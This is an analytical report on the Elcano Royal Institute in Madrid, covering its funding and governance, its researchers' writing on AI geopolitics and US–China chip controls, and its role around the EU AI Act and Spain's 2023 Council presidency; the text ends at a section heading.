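# The Elcano Royal Institute on AI geopolitics and the EU AI Act

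## The institute, its funding and its place in Spanish policy

The Elcano Royal Institute (Real Instituto Elcano) is a think tank in Madrid that studies international affairs and what they mean for Spain. Four Spanish ministries and the state railway company, Renfe, set it up as a private foundation on 26 November 2001. Companies including Telefónica, the defence and technology firm Indra and the media group PRISA also provided money. The institute is named after Juan Sebastián de Elcano, who commanded the expedition that completed the first voyage round the world. Artificial intelligence is a small part of its work, which also covers terrorism, energy, migration, Latin America and Spain's image abroad. Its researchers first studied AI as a geopolitical contest between the United States and China, and later took up European law and industrial policy.

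### Who governs it and who pays

King Felipe VI is honorary president of the board of trustees, the institute's highest governing body. The board holds two ordinary meetings a year, approves the budget, the accounts and the plan of work, and appoints the president and the director. Real Instituto Elcano's *Memoria 2025* (2026), the latest annual report, lists the board's members at 1 June 2026. They include the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, culture and the economy, four former prime ministers (two Socialists and two conservatives), the mayor of Madrid, the governor of the Bank of Spain and the institute's past presidents. The main opposition party proposes one trustee. Some two dozen companies fill most of the other places, among them Santander, BBVA, Repsol, Inditex and Airbus. Amazon, IBM, Indra and Telefónica also have seats, and all four have a direct commercial interest in how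 Europe regulates AI.

Eduardo Serra and Gustavo Suárez Pertierra, both former defence ministers, were the institute's first two presidents. Emilio Lamo de Espinosa, a sociologist and the institute's first director, was president from 2012 to 2020. José Juan Ruiz, a former chief economist of the Inter-American Development Bank, took over in January 2021. In June 2026 the board postponed choosing his successor until an extraordinary session that September, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *The Elcano Institute will appoint José Juan Ruiz's successor as president* (2026). The historian Charles Powell has been director since 2012.

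Companies provided most of the institute's income in 2025. The total was €5,646,234, of which 77% was private and 23% public. Corporate trustees paid €3.9 million, or 69% of the total, and companies with looser ties to the institute paid about €500,000. Institutional trustees, such as the ministries, paid €754,351, and research projects brought in €498,392.

Public and private income are harder to separate than those percentages suggest. Institutional trustees and projects together supply 22% of income, so even if every project were publicly funded, a little of the 23% counted as public must come from elsewhere, presumably from a state-owned trustee such as Renfe. The Spanish state is also a large shareholder in Indra and Telefónica, whose payments presumably count as private. The accounts give only a combined figure for all the corporate trustees, so outsiders cannot tell how much Amazon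 or Telefónica contributes.

Spending exceeded income by €275,938 in 2025, after a shortfall of €146,641 the year before. The institute had net assets of €1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it can bear deficits of that size for a while, but it wants to grow. According to The Diplomat in Spain, the board approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 in December 2025. The plan sets a target budget of €7.5 million to €8 million by 2030, a third to two fifths more than the institute's 2025 income. In the letter that opens the annual report, Ruiz argues that the institute works with less money than its European peers and must close the gap to be relevant and independent. The institute promises in the plan to raise the money without relying too heavily on any one backer.

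Companies that fund the institute as trustees share in governing the foundation. Below them are two tiers of partner: "protecting" partners, who follow several lines of research, and "collaborating" partners, whose interest is narrower. The corporate programme had 46 companies in 2025 and offered them more than 50 private briefings, 11 private meetings and places in working groups, where their staff meet researchers and civil servants. At one meeting, Marcus Jadotte, a Google vice-president for public affairs, talked about cloud infrastructure and the adoption of AI in Europe. The public could attend 36 of the institute's 193 events in 2025.

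### The work on technology and the people who do it

The institute studies AI mainly through its research programme on technology and economic change, one of ten themes. In 2025 its researchers studied the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, the InvestAI funding scheme, the "AI factories" (supercomputing centres open to AI developers) and EuroStack, a proposal for European-made digital infrastructure. They recommended a European approach distinct from those of Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. They also examined whether American technology shares were in a bubble, and found that the market was expensive but showed no clear signs of a general bubble.

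The cybersecurity work has closer ties to the state. Félix Arteaga and Javier Alonso Lecuit lead a working group on cyber policy. In 2025 the institute and the interior ministry's cybersecurity office jointly tracked how Spain was writing NIS2, an EU directive on network security, into national law. They did this for the National Cybersecurity Forum, in which government and private bodies cooperate.

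For 2026 the institute planned to study how venture capital and public money shape European AI start-ups, how large technology companies act as geopolitical players, and what effect the Commission's proposals to simplify digital rules would have. Of some seventy publications listed in Real Instituto Elcano's *Plan de Actuación 2026* (2026), only the study of start-up finance has AI as its named subject. The Commission's amendments to the AI Act fall under the broader heading of simplification.

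A handful of people have written most of what matters here:

- Raquel Jorge Ricart wrote on technology policy as an analyst and is now a non-resident fellow, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Raquel Jorge Ricart*. She had earlier helped plan Spain's first strategy for technology diplomacy, under contract to the foreign ministry.
- Judith Arnal, a senior analyst, leads the working group on industrial policy, regulation and competitiveness.
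- Darío García de Viedma is a fellow in technology and digital policy and leads the working group on technological change. He came from IE University and, before that, a company that used machine learning to measure public opinion, as Elcano Royal Institute's *Darío García de Viedma* records.
- Paula Oliver Llorente is a research assistant, who also coordinated a programme for young people's ideas on the EU.
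- Andrés Ortega, a journalist who had worked as an analyst in the prime minister's office, wrote essays on AI well before the AI Act existed.

In February 2026 the institute adopted a protocol for its researchers' own use of AI, which Ruiz calls probably the first of its kind at a Spanish think tank. It requires human supervision, checks of data and references, openness with readers and protection of confidential material. Every publication must state how much the author used AI and at which stages, from gathering data to drafting. Authors check their own work first, and a committee on responsible use then reviews it. The 2026 papers should therefore include a disclosure that earlier ones lack, although it starts from the author's own account.

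### Activity, access and influence

The institute produced 326 publications in 2025, about three quarters of them in Spanish. Its staff gave more than 1,000 interviews, and the media mentioned it about 7,500 times, a record. These figures don't measure its influence on policy. Ruiz warns in the same letter against confusing activity with influence or quantity with quality, though the letter also presents the record media coverage as a sign that people hear the institute's voice.

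Ruiz's letter also cites experimental research on influence, in which a recommendation from an ideologically aligned source raised the chance that its recipient would adopt a policy by more than 65% compared with a control group. A recommendation from the opposite camp had no detectable effect. Ruiz names no study, so the figure is hard to assess. If it is roughly right, having both main parties on the board helps the institute keep access to whoever governs but also limits its influence, because neither party is likely to see the institute as fully its own.

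The institute's access to officials is better evidence of its influence than media counts, and it is well documented. Within the National Cybersecurity Forum, the institute coordinates the working group on regulation and leads the one on the strategic agenda. It sits on foreign ministry advisory groups on women, peace and security and on feminist foreign policy. At the request of the Department of National Security, its researchers helped revise Spain's strategy against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also heads a consortium with two better-known think tanks, Bruegel and the European Council on Foreign Relations, that has a five-year contract to advise the European Parliament on foreign policy. The Diplomat in Spain reported that, before Spain's presidency of the EU Council, the trustees discussed the institute's role in the debates about the presidency. These roles show that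 officials are willing to listen to the institute, but not what they did afterwards, and none of these bodies deals chiefly with AI.

Outside judgements are scarcer. In 2018 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed the method of the institute's Global Presence Index, which measures how far countries project themselves abroad, and the institute planned to ask for a second review in 2026. The Centre is a competent outside reviewer, but the index covers trade, troops and culture, so the review provides little evidence about the quality of the papers on AI.

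The institute has long called itself "a non-partisan, though not neutral, institution", a phrase quoted in The Diplomat in Spain's *The King, Albares, Robles and Cuerpo attend the meeting of the Board* (2025). "Non-partisan" is fair. Independence from government and business is harder to establish, because some of the same people are involved in more than one of them. Carlos Cuerpo, the economy minister, is a trustee and a member of the Scientific Council, the institute's outside advisory body. The secretary of state for foreign affairs also sits on that council. Ruiz sits on the economy minister's advisory council, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *José Juan Ruiz*. Amazon's director of public policy for Spain and Portugal, whose job is to deal with governments, attended the board meeting of June 2026. Jorge Ricart ran the Brussels office of Adigital, the Spanish trade association for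 the digital economy, while still an associate of the institute, according to CEPS's *Raquel Jorge Ricart*.

None of this shows that a company or ministry ever altered a conclusion, and the backers, which include a steelmaker, a brewer and a railway, have no obvious common position on AI. They are more likely to influence which questions the institute studies. In its action plan, Elcano thanks trustees and partners for helping to identify the subjects that deserve special attention, so sponsors could shape its work without changing the text of any paper. A reader might reasonably expect more on compliance costs and competitiveness than on, say, the grievances of people refused a job by an algorithm, though this would need to be checked against the papers.

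The general election of 29 November 2026 could change the institute's board of trustees, because some seats go with political office. If the government changes, the successors of four ministers will take their seats, the new opposition will nominate a trustee, and the outgoing prime minister will gain a seat. Its funding is more stable, since less than a quarter of it is public. A new government could affect the institute's access more than its budget, because it would decide whom to invite and which advisory groups to keep.

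### The law, its reach abroad and the Council presidency

Much of the institute's writing on AI since 2021 concerns the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The institute held workshops on the Act with industry associations in 2023 and published a critical paper on it in 2026. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, so the same software may carry almost no duties in a video game but heavy ones when an employer uses it to screen applicants.

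The Act's top tier consists of banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose on the Act's own list, which includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration control and the courts. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system complies with the Act before they sell it. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter transparency rules, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at a fabrication. Most other systems face few or no new obligations. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence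 or national security purposes.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The Act therefore gives their providers separate duties, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) delayed some of the Act's duties and added bans.

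European hopes for the AI Act rested partly on the Brussels Effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2012 term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may apply a European rule everywhere because one product for the whole world costs less than two, or foreign governments may copy the rule into their own law. According to Bradford, companies apply a rule everywhere only when the market is large, regulators can enforce strict rules, consumers cannot move elsewhere, and the product is costly to split by region. The last condition is the doubtful one for AI, because a company can withhold a feature from Europe, as Apple did in 2024 with its new AI functions, citing EU competition rules for digital platforms. If splitting the product is cheap, a strict law may change little beyond what Europeans can buy.

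Three institutions take part in making such a law. The Commission proposes a text, as it did for the AI Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, then each settle a position and must eventually agree on identical wording. They do most of the bargaining in closed meetings known as trilogues, which the Commission attends as drafter and mediator.

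The Council's presidency, which passes from one member state to the next every six months, negotiates on the Council's behalf. Its officials chair the working parties, set the order of business and write the first draft of each compromise, which can give them considerable influence when time is short. They negotiate on a mandate from the other governments and must return to the national ambassadors in Brussels when they want to go beyond it. A deal needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The presidency is also supposed to broker agreement and keep its own national wishes in check. Spain held the post from July to December 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act.

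## Early writing on AI as a contest between the United States and China, 2018 to early 2023

The institute first approached AI as a question of which states would hold power. The journalist Andrés Ortega published a book on robots in 2016, *La imparable marcha de los robots* ("The unstoppable march of the robots"), and then wrote a series of short columns for the institute on technology and world politics. The institute's index page *Technology and economics* lists his pieces from late 2017 on disinformation, gene editing and whether big data might revive central planning. It also lists his comment of 20 February 2018, which put AI on the institute's agenda.

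### A race with three runners

In the Elcano Royal Institute comment *A global Cold War over Artificial Intelligence*, Ortega described a race between China, the United States and Europe that would decide economic and military dominance. He took the Cold War label from Eurasia Group, a consultancy that had listed a "global tech Cold War" among the year's ten greatest risks. He wrote that private companies set the pace in the United States, that the state did so in China in close coordination with the big platforms, and that Europe was a mixture of the two.

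Ortega thought Europe was "not badly placed", mostly because of its research. In 2016, China published more academic articles on AI than the EU's 28 members for the first time, but the EU still led among the 5% most cited, followed by China and then the United States. Europe had 32 of the world's top 100 AI research institutions, compared with 30 in the United States and 15 in China. Among China's strengths, he listed 1.6 million science and engineering graduates in 2017, more than 730 million internet users, and a plan for an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030.

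These figures don't support much optimism about Europe, because articles and institutes measure research, and the dominance Ortega was writing about depends on who builds and sells AI systems. He conceded that Europe had no platforms to compare with Google or Alibaba and would have to "develop a different model", but he did not describe one. His figure for European investment, €11.2 billion in 2017, comes from the European Commission's in-house think tank and covers the whole technology sector.

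He also backed away from his own title, writing that the race might leave everyone better off and that companies might not line up with their governments. Google, for example, was opening AI research centres in both China and France. Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher of CIDOB, a think tank in Barcelona, later took a similar doubt further in *The other geopolitics of AI*, arguing that AI development is far more global and varied than talk of a race between great powers suggests.

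A month later Ortega wrote about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had used Facebook data to target wavering American voters. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Psychographic advertising* argued that almost any company, government or private group with personal data and some technical skill could do the same. Ortega named Barack Obama's campaigns as the pioneers. He cited an MIT study that found false news spreads faster and further than true news, partly because people like novelty. The remedies he discussed were better journalism, a code of practice for platforms, more open algorithms and media education. He was wary of going further, because dictators use disinformation as a pretext for censorship, and at least ten African governments had shut down social media or messaging services around elections in 2016.

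All this shows that such targeting was possible, but Ortega offered no evidence that it changed votes. By 2020 the Elcano Royal Institute had published a comment concluding that foreign bots could meddle a good deal but gain little real political influence. More important for what followed, Ortega expected platforms to end up applying the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, outside the EU too. This is known as the Brussels Effect, though he did not use the term.

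### Three kinds of power

José María Blanco and Jessica Cohen, who both worked for the Spanish private security company Prosegur, wrote the institute's first full analysis of the subject, published in July 2018. *Inteligencia artificial y poder* (Blanco and Cohen, 2018) links to Ortega's comment and shares its premise that states were racing for leadership.

Blanco and Cohen draw on other people's definitions of AI. John McCarthy, who coined the term in 1956, called it the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Nils Nilsson's broader definition covers any technology that can act with foresight in its surroundings. Blanco and Cohen distinguish "weak" AI, such as Apple's Siri, which is trained for narrow tasks, from "strong" AI, which would approach human mental abilities in general. They expected the real disruption to come from strong AI, thanks to more data, cheaper computing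 and better algorithms. But the techniques they list as its foundations, such as machine learning and image recognition, were already used in the weak systems of 2018. Their figures for investment and market share also describe those systems, so they support a forecast about strong AI with evidence about weak AI.

Following a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, they hold that AI changes economic, military and informational power:

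- **Economic power** grows through new products and higher productivity, which together might add 14% to world output by 2030.
- **Military power** shifts as AI gives robots partial or full autonomy, speeds the use of unmanned combat aircraft and enters weapons that can kill without a human operator. Blanco and Cohen also foresaw mobile, robotic versions of improvised bombs.
- **Informational power** comes from using personal data to profile people and then spreading disinformation automatically through many channels at once. Governments could turn the same tools on their own citizens.

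Some of the numbers are unusable as printed because the authors translated the English "billion", a thousand million, as the Spanish *billón*, a million million. They put world investment in AI in 2016 at 26 to 39 *billones* of dollars, which would have been at least a third of everything the world produced that year. The McKinsey study they cite gives the figure in billions.

Blanco and Cohen rank the United States first by market share, followed by China and Israel. They describe Europe as a set of national efforts of very different sizes. France had promised €1.5 billion, Britain planned to spend around $200 million, and Germany had declared that it would compete without naming any actions or sums. EU research funding had so far produced limited results. Spain was "far from rivalling" any of these, with no strategy or budget and only a white paper in preparation since 2017. Their picture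 is bleaker than Ortega's from five months earlier, mainly because they counted money and plans, while he had counted publications. The following June, Félix Arteaga and Ortega addressed Spain's lack of a strategy by proposing a national AI ecosystem in *Hacia un ecosistema español de Inteligencia Artificial* (2019).

Blanco and Cohen based their governance proposals on cybersecurity. They wanted teams of friendly hackers to attack AI systems before criminals did, formal checks that software behaves as specified, and security controls in every connected device. They took these ideas from an international report on the malicious use of AI. The advice is sensible, and it is close to what their employer sells. It does little to address the rivalry between states that takes up most of their paper, since a well-defended system can still serve a government that wants to dominate its neighbours.

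### From ethical principles to technical standards

By early 2019 governments, companies and professional bodies had issued almost 90 sets of ethical principles for AI. In the working paper *Geopolítica de la ética en Inteligencia Artificial*, Ortega Klein (2020) treats this activity as another part of the contest between the United States and China. The principles were much alike: AI should be human-centred, trustworthy, fair and explainable, and it should respect human autonomy and do no harm. In June 2019 the G20 adopted its own set, which China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all signed.

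Ortega inferred that such agreement committed the parties to little. Chinese institutions could endorse privacy and dignity in the Beijing principles of 2019 while the state ran mass digital surveillance. He expected the real conflict to come when governments wrote the principles into binding rules and engineers wrote them into code. The United States would then think in terms of risk, the EU in terms of privacy and precaution, and China in terms of state control. He thought others would fill the gap if Americans and Europeans couldn't agree on the basics, and he closed with the sentence "La regulación es poder" (regulation is power).

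This is the best of the early papers because it explains why the signatures meant so little, but its forecast is weaker. Ortega showed that European data rules had bound foreign companies, but admitted that few people had noticed the GDPR in their daily lives. The power he had in mind was therefore at least as much over companies' paperwork as over technology's effects on people. He also never explained how China would get its rules adopted abroad. The EU later passed the AI Act without waiting for Washington.

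Ortega argued that anyone who demands transparency from AI should also demand it from those who fund research on AI ethics, and noted that Google had given Oxford University alone £17 million. Just before that, he praised Telefónica's proposals on digital ethics as constructive, without mentioning there that Telefónica helped to fund the institute. Nothing suggests that the funding influenced his praise, but by his own standard he should have told readers about it.

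Later in 2020, Ortega and two co-authors wrote a brief on what should follow the principles. It was written for Think20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, during Saudi Arabia's presidency, and the institute republished it. *Managing the Transition to a Multi-Stakeholder Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Abdala, Ortega and Pomares, 2020) argues that AI must be "governable and interoperable". AI is governable if public bodies can exercise sustained control over it. Interoperability allows countries to keep different rules, provided the rules have enough in common for systems to work together across borders.

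They made four proposals. The G20 should first gather experts to agree on what contested words such as "fairness" and "security" mean. Countries should then turn principles into technical standards, because principles alone rely on goodwill and offer no incentive to comply. Existing bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' association IEEE, should do much of that work, with companies, researchers and governments all taking part. Finally, governments should publish how their automated decision systems work, and developers should test their code before release, monitor it in use, and record who wrote each part, when and why.

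The most practical idea in the brief is to use trade law. World Trade Organization members must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard for AI could acquire some legal force without a new treaty. However, the obligation covers goods, and companies sell much of their AI as an online service. A harder problem, which Abdala and colleagues acknowledge, is that setting standards gives leverage to whoever leads, and the United States and China had both made it a priority. The brief relies on discussion in the G20, where both countries sit, to settle the matter. This plan needs a good deal of goodwill, which Abdala and colleagues fault the ethical principles for assuming.

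### Military AI

The institute has published little on military AI, although it studies security and began by describing AI as a struggle for military dominance. Blanco and Cohen gave the subject one paragraph. In his 2020 paper, Ortega left military applications for another occasion, adding only that swarms of robots with no central controller would make it hard to say who was responsible for an attack. Arteaga went further in a chapter on the strategic setting that covered the United States, China, Russia and Israel. But the chapter appeared in a Defence Ministry volume, the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos' *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la defensa* (2019). The institute's later work on the AI Act did not fill the gap, because the law also excludes military systems.

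In Ortega's view, states readily agree on principles but disagree over how to apply them, yet even agreement on principles has since become hard to get for military AI. Spain's foreign and defence ministries hosted the third international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) presents the summit as proof of Spanish leadership. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of about 80 states signed its non-binding recommendations. Lagona, in *A Race Without Rules*, a personal blog, notes that neither the United States nor China signed, and that some sixty states had endorsed the previous summit's text in Seoul.

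### The technology war reaches Europe

Until 2023 the institute's writers tended to reassure Europeans. In a June 2019 comment on the same Elcano Royal Institute index, Miguel Otero Iglesias judged from preliminary research that Sweden's Ericsson was at least as advanced in 5G as China's Huawei. Enrique Feás, a senior analyst, was much gloomier in *The US-China technology war and its effects on Europe* (2023), published in Spanish on 2 February and in English at the end of the month. It is mostly about semiconductors, on which AI depends. The institute's longer study of generative AI, *La geopolítica de la Inteligencia Artificial Generativa*, followed in 2024.

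Feás thought the United States wanted both to stop China from catching up and to pull further ahead. It pursued the first aim through export controls, and he showed how each control exposed a gap that the next was meant to close.

In 2015 the US Commerce Department began investigating ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had passed American technology on to Iran and North Korea. It later put ZTE on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies to which exports need a licence, and added Huawei in May 2019. The Huawei listing disappointed US officials because it covered only chips shipped from the United States, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made many of the chips that American companies designed. In August 2020 the government therefore claimed authority over any chip made for Huawei with American equipment, anywhere in the world. Most of the world's chip plants use such equipment,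 so they complied. Companies that feared sanctions also began to hoard chips, which worsened the pandemic shortage.

In 2022 SMIC, a Shanghai manufacturer already under sanctions, produced a 7-nanometre chip (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). That September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, replaced the old goal of staying a few generations ahead with "as large of a lead as possible". The US export controls of 7 October 2022 put the new goal into practice. They covered the whole of China rather than named companies, and applied to advanced chips, the machines that make them, advanced computing and supercomputers. They also barred American citizens from helping China with these technologies, since AI needs skilled people as well as hardware.

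Feás expected controls imposed by one country to weaken as supply chains adjusted, which was why Washington was courting the Netherlands and Japan. The United States later organised its partners, most recently in Pax Silica, a set of alliances on chips and AI supply chains. But Washington also weakened the controls itself, after less than three years of consistently pursuing "as large a lead as possible". According to *China's Technological Rise* (2025), by the Spanish economic research foundation Funcas, President Trump allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its less advanced AI chips to China in July 2025, and a black market supplied restricted ones.

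The second aim relied on subsidies. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $52.7 billion, of which $39 billion was for factories, and added a 25% tax break on investment. China answered that December with a package of more than $143 billion. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had their own schemes.

Feás saw the subsidies as the main danger to Europe. Companies might move investment across the Atlantic, leaving Europe behind in technology and dependent on others. The EU made less than 10% of the world's chips and was strong only in basic design components and manufacturing tools. The Commission had proposed a European Chips Act worth €43 billion to raise that share to 20%, but governments were reluctant to pay for it jointly. Feás argued that if each government paid separately, spending would depend on the state of national budgets and would be too low overall.

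The export controls affect Europe more directly through ASML, but Feás's analysis of this is thin. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so American controls restrict what one of Europe's most valuable companies may sell. Feás mentions the deal with the Netherlands as part of American diplomacy and leaves it out of his section on Europe. He also wrongly lists Infineon, which is based in Munich, as American, and puts China's chip imports at $33 billion a year, "even greater than oil", when the true figure was more than ten times that.

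Feás recommended that the EU treat advanced technology as a public good and finance it jointly, perhaps through a European sovereignty fund. He also said it should settle the argument over state aid, simplify its rules and accept more risk. But he acknowledged that spending had often not worked. China had spent heavily since 2015 and barely raised its share of chip design and manufacturing, Intel and Samsung had not caught up with Taiwan's TSMC, and the Commission admitted that its own 2013 chip strategy had failed. He concluded that subsidies were necessary but insufficient. That may be right, but he didn't estimate how much investment Europe stood to lose, and he gave no reason to think that €43 billion would succeed where larger sums had not.

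## The Spanish presidency, the AI Act and Spain's own AI policy, 2023 to 2024

Spain took over the presidency of the EU Council on 1 July 2023, five months after Feás urged Europe to spend more on chips. The member states had settled their position on the AI Act in December 2022 and the European Parliament had adopted its own in June 2023, so the Spanish negotiators had to reconcile two finished texts. Carme Artigas, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led for the Council. The hardest disputes were over police use of facial recognition and over general-purpose AI models, which France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave largely to self-regulation. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks.

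Spain's digital ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), credits the presidency with driving the Act's approval "decisively". This is fair on timing, because the Parliament's term was about to end and a failure in December might have cost the EU another year. The presidency had less control over the content because of its mandate from the other governments.

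### Workshops with the technology industry

The institute held two workshops on digital policy in May and June 2023, shortly before the presidency began. Its partners were DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels association of the digital industry, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Adigital, its Spanish counterpart. Adigital's *Key policies for digitalization during the Spanish Presidency* (2023) sets out the conclusions in English. It is dated September, which is why the workshops are sometimes placed in that month. The institute published a Spanish version, *Políticas principales de digitalización durante la presidencia española* (2023), on 28 November, ten days before the deal on the AI Act. Both versions describe the participants only as Spanish and EU institutions, experts and companies, without naming or counting them.

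The organisers wanted an "ambitious and balanced" compromise on the AI Act and warned against rigid rules for such a fast-changing technology. They argued that start-ups should not face disproportionate liability, administrative obstacles or cumbersome procedures. They also thought the law should not make it harder for large companies to innovate, because European businesses, universities and public bodies use their services. They supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems and their compliance with the rules under supervision, and wanted other countries to follow Spain's example.

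They made more precise requests about the Data Act, a separate EU law on who may use the data that connected products such as cars and industrial machines generate. They wanted a clear statement of which data it covered, safeguards against misuse, compensation that reflected what companies had spent collecting data, and limits on what governments could demand.

Open strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of acting independently where it must while staying open to trade. The organisers took this to mean building up Europe's own capacity in crucial areas, adopting new technology quickly and keeping foreign partners, including suppliers of raw materials. They presented the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which had just made it legally easy again to send personal data to the United States, as a model for enforcing both new laws. That reading of autonomy suits companies that sell American cloud services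 in Europe. The organisers did not discuss whether relying on those services might itself make Europe dependent, a question that became central to the institute's later work.

The final laws met many of these requests:

| Request | What the final law provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: sandboxes across the EU | Every member state must have at least one | Yes |
| AI Act: lighter burden on start-ups | Small companies get priority in sandboxes, simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but the main duties for high-risk systems still apply | Partly |
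| AI Act: protect large companies' capacity to innovate | New duties for providers of general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful | Doubtful |
| AI Act: enforcement modelled on EU–US agreements | The Act binds foreign providers who sell in the EU, with or without an agreement | No |
| Data Act: clear scope | Raw and lightly processed data are in, and conclusions drawn from them are out | Yes |
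| Data Act: safeguards against misuse | Protection for trade secrets, and a ban on using the data to build a competing product | Yes |
| Data Act: compensation | Companies may charge other businesses a reasonable price that reflects their investment, but small businesses pay only the cost | Largely |
| Data Act: limits on government demands | Public bodies must show an "exceptional need" | Yes |

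This is not evidence of successful lobbying. The Parliament and the Council agreed the Data Act on 27 June 2023, before Spain's presidency started, so by September the organisers were asking for changes to a settled text. The Council formally adopted it the day before the institute published the Spanish version. Participants may have raised the same points with officials in May, but industry groups had been making them for more than a year. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already included sandboxes, and the organisers noted that the draft under negotiation did too.

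The organisers' conclusions also don't mention facial recognition or general-purpose models, the subjects of the two disputes that nearly stopped the AI Act from passing, although ChatGPT had been public for six months when the workshops began. The conclusions would have been of little use to anyone negotiating in December.

The institute wrote the conclusions with two trade associations, which affects how far readers can rely on them. A think tank may reasonably bring companies and officials together, and the institute disclosed its partners on the first page. But the conclusions use "we" throughout, record no disagreement, and mention no trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation. Readers can't tell which points came from the institute's researchers and which from companies that would have to comply with the law. The conclusions are best read as an industry position that the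 institute was willing to endorse and in which some of its corporate trustees had a stake.

Some of the praise for Spain is also hard to justify. The organisers credited Spain's seventh place in the EU's index of digital progress to the government's support for the technology industry as part of open strategic autonomy. But the ranking came from the 2022 edition, which was too early to show much about a programme for a presidency that began in July 2023.

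### Generative AI and the question of who was ahead

The day before it released the workshop conclusions, the institute published its first long study of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. In *The geopolitics of Generative AI*, Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés (2023) returned to the race between states that Ortega had described in 2018. They had written it as a chapter for PromethEUs, a network of southern European think tanks. Pau Álvarez-Aragonés worked for London Politica, a political risk consultancy.

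They compared countries by three main indicators:

- **Company value.** Microsoft, worth $2.44 trillion, and Alphabet, worth $1.72 trillion, headed a list of companies using generative AI. Alibaba, the highest Chinese company, came seventh with $242 billion. No European company made the top twelve.
- **Patents.** China had filed 4,636 applications for AI patents, 64.8% of the world total, against 1,416 from the United States (19.8%) and 532 from South Korea.
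- **Venture capital.** Investors had put about $22 billion into generative AI start-ups since 2019. American companies received $20 billion of it, European ones $1 billion and Asian ones $790 million.

Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés concluded that neither power led outright. China was ahead in patents and had slightly more newly funded start-ups (22 against 21 in the first half of 2023), while the United States was far ahead in funding and strong in chip design and cloud computing. They thought that censorship and licensing would slow Chinese companies, and that export controls would make it harder for them to train large models. The institute covered chips in two other papers in late 2023, a policy paper by Arnal, García García and Jorge Ricart and an analysis by Jorge Ricart of EU-China relations in semiconductors.

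The evidence only weakly supports a draw between the two powers, because some of the indicators are much better than others. Market capitalisation covers everything a company does, so Microsoft's figure reflects decades of selling Windows and Office. The patent figures cover AI in general and count applications, which are a poor guide to quality. They are also inconsistent. Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés give China 4,636 applications and 64.8% of the total, then a few lines later give it 29,853 for 2022 and a share of just over 40%, without explaining the difference. Venture capital is the only one of the three indicators that measures generative AI itself, and it showed an overwhelming American lead, though OpenAI alone accounted for at least $8 billion of it.

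The figures for Europe are also inconsistent. Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés warned that the EU might not make the world's top three for venture capital, yet their own regional figures put Europe second, ahead of the whole of Asia. Their figure for Europe probably includes Britain, which would explain some of the gap, but they do not say so. They also report that only four of the top 167 public research bodies for patents were European, and then rank one of those four 185th. Europe's share is still poor, at $1 billion out of $22 billion, but the comparison was less careful than its precise figures make it look.

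These numbers are now out of date. By November 2026 American companies had a clear lead in the most capable models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies are American. Chinese developers are some months behind them, but make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Investment predicted the American lead better than patents did, though China stayed closer than its small share of venture capital suggested.

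Because Europe was behind commercially, Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés proposed that it lead in rules and diplomacy. The AI Act would set obligations for generative AI, and the EU would then raise the subject in its technology partnerships with the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore. These partnerships had dealt mostly with definitions, standards and testing, and hardly mentioned generative AI. By moving first, the EU could agree common principles with friendly governments and promote them in bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations. Ortega had argued in 2020 that regulation is power, and the proposal would have the EU use it that way.

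Its weak point is that a digital partnership lacks the market access behind the Brussels Effect, and the study suggests no other incentive for partners to follow. Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés were more realistic about economic security, where the Commission had put AI second on a list of ten critical technologies and asked member states to assess the risks by the end of 2023. They expected governments to disagree, as they had over 5G, about whether generative AI was a security threat, an economic matter or simply something to regulate. They also doubted that anyone could yet monitor the technology well enough to manage dependence on it.

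In April 2024 Real Instituto Elcano published the study in Spanish as a policy paper. It is longer but adds little beyond a summary, footnotes and a few explanations, and its figures are the same. Parts of its account of the AI Act, which Spain's government had just negotiated, were already out of date. The Parliament had approved the final Act in March, but the policy paper still describes the Parliament's earlier plan for three levels of obligations and says it remains to be seen how the "proposal" will treat generative AI. It also refers to the national risk assessments due by the end of 2023 as a future task.

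### Spain's strategy, agency and sandbox

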